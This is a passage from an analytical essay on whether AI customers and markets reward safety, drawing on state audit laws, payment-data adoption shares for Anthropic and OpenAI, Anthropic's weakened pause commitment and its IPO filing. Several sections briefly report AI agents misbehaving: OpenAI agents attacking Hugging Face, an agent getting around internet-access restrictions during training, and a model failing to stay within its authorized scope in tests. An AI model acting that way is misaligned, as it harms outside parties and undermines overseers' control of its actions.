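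Scale thresholds are the usual way to exempt smaller developers from such rules. Illinois, for example, doesn't require audits of developers with less than $500 million in revenue. For a developer just above that threshold, $5 million is 1% of revenue. The industry doesn't seem to see every such rule as a benefit, since several technology trade associations opposed SB 813 even though it was voluntary.

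The thresholds don't remove the problem entirely. In Illinois, smaller developers that train very large models still have to publish reports and disclose serious incidents. When a developer modifies an existing model, the computing that went into the original also counts toward the 10²⁶ threshold, so a start-up that adapts a huge open-weight model might be covered. Once large developers publish audits, customers may expect them from every developer. California's AB 1405 could also favor established companies in the auditing market, because it exempts licensed accountants from some of its requirements.

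An exemption also reduces safety, because it can help a newcomer win customers by taking fewer precautions, as in the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues. A small developer can build a dangerous model, especially as training becomes cheaper. If public money, or a fund that large developers pay into, covered small developers' audits, newcomers would still be checked but wouldn't bear the expense.

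## What has the AI market rewarded so far?

By November 2026, most of these laws and certificates were too new to have changed what customers bought. The AI market of 2025 and 2026 therefore gives a rough idea of what customers reward without them. Anthropic is the most useful company to follow, because it has long argued that safety and commercial success can go together. In 2026, it overtook OpenAI in the share of businesses paying for its models, in one large sample of American businesses. It is unclear whether safety contributed much to that.

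### The race to the top

Dario Amodei's case for a race to the top depends on an AI company setting an example. The company has to face the trade-offs between safety and sales, and show that it can do well on safety while staying competitive. Its rivals then have reasons to copy it, because regulators can point to it, researchers may prefer to work there and customers sometimes care about safety.

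Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agrees that customers complain when a model is unreliable and that developers then hurry to fix it. But he argues that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that every developer becomes safe enough. His example is the safety framework that Anthropic published in September 2023, which tied the release of more capable models to stronger safeguards. Anthropic often cites it as a success for the race to the top, because other developers followed with their own. But Meta took 17 months to publish one, long enough for a developer to release about eight models at the recent pace of one every couple of months.

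Adler therefore wants binding minimum standards as well as a race to the top. He adds that, as far as he knows, Anthropic has never claimed the race would be enough. The delay also makes it unclear what finally persuaded Meta. It may have been governments rather than customers.

### What the payment records show

The payments company Ramp, whose records showed businesses buying from several developers at once, publishes the share of its business customers that pay each developer. According to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, 7% of these customers paid Anthropic in March 2025 and 14.3% did that October. By October 2026, the share had reached 44.8%, according to a November update by Ramp's lead economist, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026).

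| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | About 35% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| May 2026 (new method) | 41.0% | 39.5% |
| July 2026 | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| August 2026 | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Ramp's figures from before and after May aren't comparable, because the company changed its method that month to capture more spending by large customers. Ramp Economics Lab's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026), which explains the change, also reports that Anthropic gained 2.5 percentage points in May and OpenAI lost 0.1. If those changes use the new method, OpenAI was still ahead in April, by 39.6% to 38.5%. Anthropic would then have overtaken OpenAI in May, not in April as Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026)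 had reported. The revision raised OpenAI's share more than Anthropic's, so the old method had probably missed more of OpenAI's customers.

The sample covers more than 70,000 American businesses, but it isn't representative. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) notes that many of them work in technology, and that the data leave out large corporations that manage their expenses through other companies. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) adds that the records miss free AI tools and AI features inside other software. The data almost certainly understate Google's share, because many businesses get its Gemini models as part of their office software.

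Counting businesses also gives a misleading picture of where the money comes from. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. In a sample of 70,000, that is about 700 businesses, mostly technology, finance and technical services firms with venture capital backing. If the other 69,300 all switched to a safer developer, at most a fifth of the revenue would move. The market therefore selects mainly for what a few hundred firms want, and they want AI for software engineering. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October.

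That may be starting to change. Customer support teams' share of this spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. A chatbot that talks to the public can embarrass its owner in ways that a programming tool can't, so these teams might pay more for reliability, though Kharazian expects them to prefer fast, cheap models.

Customers also remain free to leave, and many already pay a competitor. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) found that 52% of businesses paying at least one of Anthropic and OpenAI paid both. Combined with the April shares, this implies that about two-thirds of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, down from 79% in January. The decline suggests that some businesses are choosing Anthropic alone.

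### Why did Anthropic grow?

Programming tools are the simplest explanation. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) attributes the company's growth to demand for its Claude models, and particularly for Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's customer base is consistent with this explanation. According to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?*, in March 2026 Anthropic led OpenAI by 66% to 59% among venture-backed businesses and by 63% to 54% in the information sector, which includes software companies.

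Anthropic grew in early 2026 despite being the more expensive choice, so a low price can't explain its growth. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* describes Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as roughly comparable, with Codex cheaper and arguably better on some benchmarks. Yet among businesses buying AI for the first time, Anthropic won about 70% of its contests with OpenAI. It had so many customers that it ran short of computing power and had to limit their use.

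Ramp's economist concluded that the reason might be reputation, and that Anthropic had become "cool". He reached this by elimination, which works only if the two products were equally good. Benchmarks can easily miss what an engineer notices after a month, such as how often an agent breaks code that used to work. If Claude Code did this less often, the reason would be quality rather than reputation. That reliability would also count as a kind of safety with a negative alignment tax, though not the kind that protects people other than the user.

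Some evidence suggests that reputation, or at least habit, affects which AI systems customers choose. In April 2026 Claude's users complained of outages, usage limits and worse results, but Anthropic's share still rose by 3.8 percentage points. New customers may have signed up because of what colleagues had said in February.

Some customers did mention safety, including the Salesforce customers in finance and health care who had asked for closer ties with Anthropic. If concerns like theirs drove the growth, Anthropic should have done best in fields where mistakes do the most harm. It led OpenAI in finance in March 2026, by 52% to 46%. But it trailed OpenAI in health care and every other sector except finance, information and professional services. Hospitals may just be slow to adopt new products, but this pattern looks more like a popular engineering tool spreading than customers looking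 for the safest supplier.

Customers may reward a reputation for safety rather than safety itself. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* finds Anthropic's actions understandable and argues that the company stands out for how it justifies them. A less careful developer could learn to give similar justifications, and customers would then need a way to check them.

Monthly totals can't separate these explanations, because the product, its price and the company's reputation were all changing at once. An event that changed only one of them would provide better evidence, and several events in 2026 came fairly close to doing so.

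### The Pentagon's designation

Early in 2026 the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove some limits on how its models could be used. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. A judge temporarily blocked the designation. The dispute didn't change how well Claude worked, so it comes close to a test of the effect of reputation alone.

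The dispute didn't drive customers away. Anthropic's share rose by 6.3 points in March, its largest monthly gain on record, and Ramp's economist wrote that businesses had "shrugged it off". But growth was already fast and speeding up, with a gain of 4.9 points in February. The dispute may have attracted customers, or Anthropic may have grown despite it.

The designation was also most threatening to companies that sell to the military, and a sample full of young technology firms probably includes few of them. Most other customers had no need to use AI in the ways the Pentagon wanted, so Anthropic's limits did not restrict them. The episode is fairly good evidence that a developer can refuse one powerful customer and keep growing, but much weaker evidence that customers chose Anthropic because of its limits.

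OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon and faced a backlash, during which the singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz publicly took up Claude. OpenAI's share fell 1.5 points in February, its largest recorded monthly fall until then. It hardly changed in March, when the effects of a boycott should have been easiest to see, and fell another 2.9 points in April. If customers had left on principle, the losses would probably have followed the news more closely. However, many businesses pay by the month or year, so cancellations can lag behind decisions.

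In February, Anthropic had weakened one of its safety commitments by removing a promise to pause development if it couldn't keep its models safe. The record gain came a month later. Customers either didn't notice, didn't mind enough to go elsewhere, or cared more about the quarrel with the Pentagon.

### Claude Fable 5 and the 30-day rule

In mid-2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* called the best AI model ever to reach the market, but businesses bought little of it. In its first month, it made up 6% of the tokens (the small pieces of text that developers charge for) that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent on Anthropic's models. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens.

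Ramp blamed Fable's price of about $10 per million tokens, twice that of Sol. In August Kharazian said Fable had disappointed because of both its price and data retention requirements set by regulators, according to *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch. Anthropic had told customers that it had to keep their Fable data for 30 days, which annoyed some of them.

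Stored conversations presumably help a developer investigate misuse, which protects the public, but they are also one more place from which a law firm's or hospital's confidential files could leak. The same rule can therefore make a model safer for the public but riskier for the buyer, who is the one paying for it. OpenAI announced new privacy protections for its customers that August, which TechCrunch presented as an attempt to outdo Anthropic. Competition was rewarding privacy here, perhaps at the expense of oversight.

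How much business Anthropic lost because of its 30-day retention rule is uncertain. Suppose a bank values a million tokens from Fable at $8 more than a million from Sol. Fable's price is $5 higher, and the retention rule adds $4 in legal work and risk. The bank would still come out $3 ahead with Fable if the higher price were the only drawback, and $4 ahead if the rule were. With both, it would lose $1, so it buys Sol. Removing either drawback would have changed the bank's decision, so neither can be singled out as the reason it chose Sol.

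A price cut that left the retention rule in place would help to show which of the two is limiting adoption. If games companies then started using Fable while banks and hospitals still avoided it, the retention rule would be the likely obstacle. The low share may also be less of a failure than it looks, because Anthropic built Fable for specialized tasks, as Kitson points out, and few businesses would want to use the most expensive model for everything.

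### Did OpenAI lose business after the Hugging Face attack?

If customers punish carelessness, OpenAI's sales should have suffered after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

OpenAI's sales didn't visibly suffer. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that OpenAI's share of Ramp's businesses rose by 0.23 percentage points in July and 0.09 in August. By September it had reached about 40.6%. Revenue grew much faster. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen by 35% since the start of the quarter, to over $40 billion (cited in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*). By October OpenAI was telling investors it was $50 billion.

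However, OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 in July, and the Financial Times credited that launch with the improvement. Nobody knows what sales would have been without the attack. If revenue would have risen by 40% rather than 35%, the attack cost OpenAI about $1.5 billion a year, and no published figure would show it. The slow growth in August is consistent with a small loss, but Anthropic gained only 0.34 points that month, when many engineers were on holiday.

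Customers who wanted to leave also had no obviously better place to go. *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground* (Kelly, 2026) describes incidents involving agents at Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI. When all the main suppliers have had accidents, comparing their market shares can't show how much buyers care about safety. Buyers might have responded by buying less AI from every supplier. New adoption did slow that summer, but price and the season could explain that equally well.

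The attack is still evidence about one kind of harm, in which the victim was another company and OpenAI's customers could keep working. A better model also came out that month. Under those conditions, any market penalty was too small to see. A failure that deleted customers' own files might well have a different result.

### Safety commitments under pressure

In its 2023 framework, Anthropic promised to define the safeguards for each more dangerous level of capability before it reached the level below. Rivals could see whether it kept this promise. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude 4 Opus with its third level of protections although its policy did not fully define the fourth. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the promise, and that its policy did define the capabilities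 that would trigger the fourth level. According to Obsolete, the policy still lacked the detailed warning tests that the original framework had promised.

The other was the promise to pause. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes it as the only line in the framework that bound the company. The February 2026 version replaced it with published goals on which Anthropic grades itself. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, defended the change by telling Time that such commitments are difficult to make alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

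Models of early release predict this behavior when a developer expects rivals to keep going. It also weakens Adler's example further. Rivals copied the framework after a long delay, and then the company that had set the example removed its strictest term. Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the promise. By 2026, when the promise had become more likely to matter, a pause would have put far more money at risk.

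OpenAI did pause some of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It announced a broader pause in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

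These decisions delayed OpenAI, and its share of Ramp's customers held steady over the following weeks. So a short delay doesn't seem ruinous, at least for a developer that has just released a strong model. But customers don't deserve credit for the pauses. OpenAI acted after its own agents had broken into other people's systems, with regulators and the press watching. An agent that exceeds its authority is also a bad product, so GPT-6.1 Astra is a poor test of whether a developer will give up sales for safety.

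### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. American law requires a company to describe its business and risks in a prospectus before doing so, which gave Anthropic an opportunity to show investors that safety brings in customers.

*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a draft of the filing reviewed for Reuters. In the draft, Anthropic said it believed that AI companies should build safe systems and that "the market will reward it", but gave no evidence that it would. It called the returns on safety spending unclear and said the work was "resource-intensive" and competed for funds with computing power and staff. The draft didn't disclose how much Anthropic spent on safety. The company had said separately that safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI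 research in a sample week in July.

The draft was more definite about speed. It attributed customer usage, and therefore revenue, to new models, and called a continuous series of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". Wang and Soni note that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier.

The version that Anthropic filed publicly on October 26 devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks. Two of them concern competition directly:

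- Other developers may not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave dangers that Anthropic's own precautions can't remove, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports.
- A serious accident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring a public backlash and strict regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

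If the second is right, a careful developer can lose sales because of a careless one, so it has good reason to support rules that bind its rivals.

Lawyers write these sections partly to protect a company from lawsuits, so a long list of dangers isn't evidence of unusual honesty or alarm. The prospectus doesn't say that safety reliably increased sales, and that omission may be more informative. Anthropic knows which customers asked about safety, which contracts depended on it and which it lost over the 30-day rule. If safety had reliably increased sales, the company would have had strong reason to say so, though it may have stayed silent for other reasons, such as keeping its methods from competitors.

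The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic's own account of its growth, in which people try Claude by themselves and then persuade their employers to buy it. By this account, the company grew because people liked the product. The article adds that two customers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and either could put a good deal of pressure on the company over a safety feature it disliked.

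thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the public filing, concludes that Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. On this reading, the company will let outside evaluators in whatever its rivals do, but won't slow down unless the industry does. The filing also claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI.

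Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on November 19, and its shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price. In one sense, the market has rewarded the company that talks most about safety, but investors were buying fast growth. Even after a slowdown, revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026).

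Public shareholders could add to the pressure for speed. Mills (2026) argues in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that developers will have to keep offering better models to justify their valuations. This pressure is limited at Anthropic because the founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. They can accept lower profits for safety even if every other shareholder objects, so that choice depends more on them than on the market.

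### How to find out what buyers would pay

People in the industry often say they want safer AI. At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in September 2026, Amodei appeared on stage to discuss a joint product, and the conversation was mostly about safety. Such statements are some evidence that customers care about safety, since companies usually choose product launch topics that interest their customers. But a customer can praise safety without paying for it, and payment records show what a business bought but not why.

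A choice experiment falls between the two. Researchers show purchasing managers many pairs of imaginary AI models that differ in price, accuracy and safety, and ask which one they would buy. Because the researchers vary each feature separately, they can estimate how much each feature matters to the managers.

Suppose the managers' answers imply that an independent safety audit adds 0.4 to a model's appeal, and that each 1% increase in price subtracts 0.05. The audit then offsets an 8% higher price (0.4/0.05). The formula that InstructGPT's reward model used for preferences between answers can also estimate the share of managers who would choose the audited model. At equal prices, its advantage in appeal is 0.4 and about 60% choose it. If it costs 20% more, the advantage becomes −0.6 and only about 35% do.

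The managers in such an experiment don't spend any money, and people tend to be more generous with imaginary budgets. A developer could check their answers against real sales by offering all its customers the same model, with an optional audit report on every new version. It could set the surcharge for the report at random between 2% and 15% for different groups of customers, so that any difference in sales between the groups would come from the surcharge.

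The most useful version would offer two reports, one on failures that hurt the customer, such as invented facts or leaked files, and one on harm to strangers, such as help with break-ins. If customers paid 8% more for a system with the first report and 1% more for one with the second, a developer could expect sales to fund a fair amount of work on reliability, but it would have to find most of the money for preventing break-ins elsewhere.
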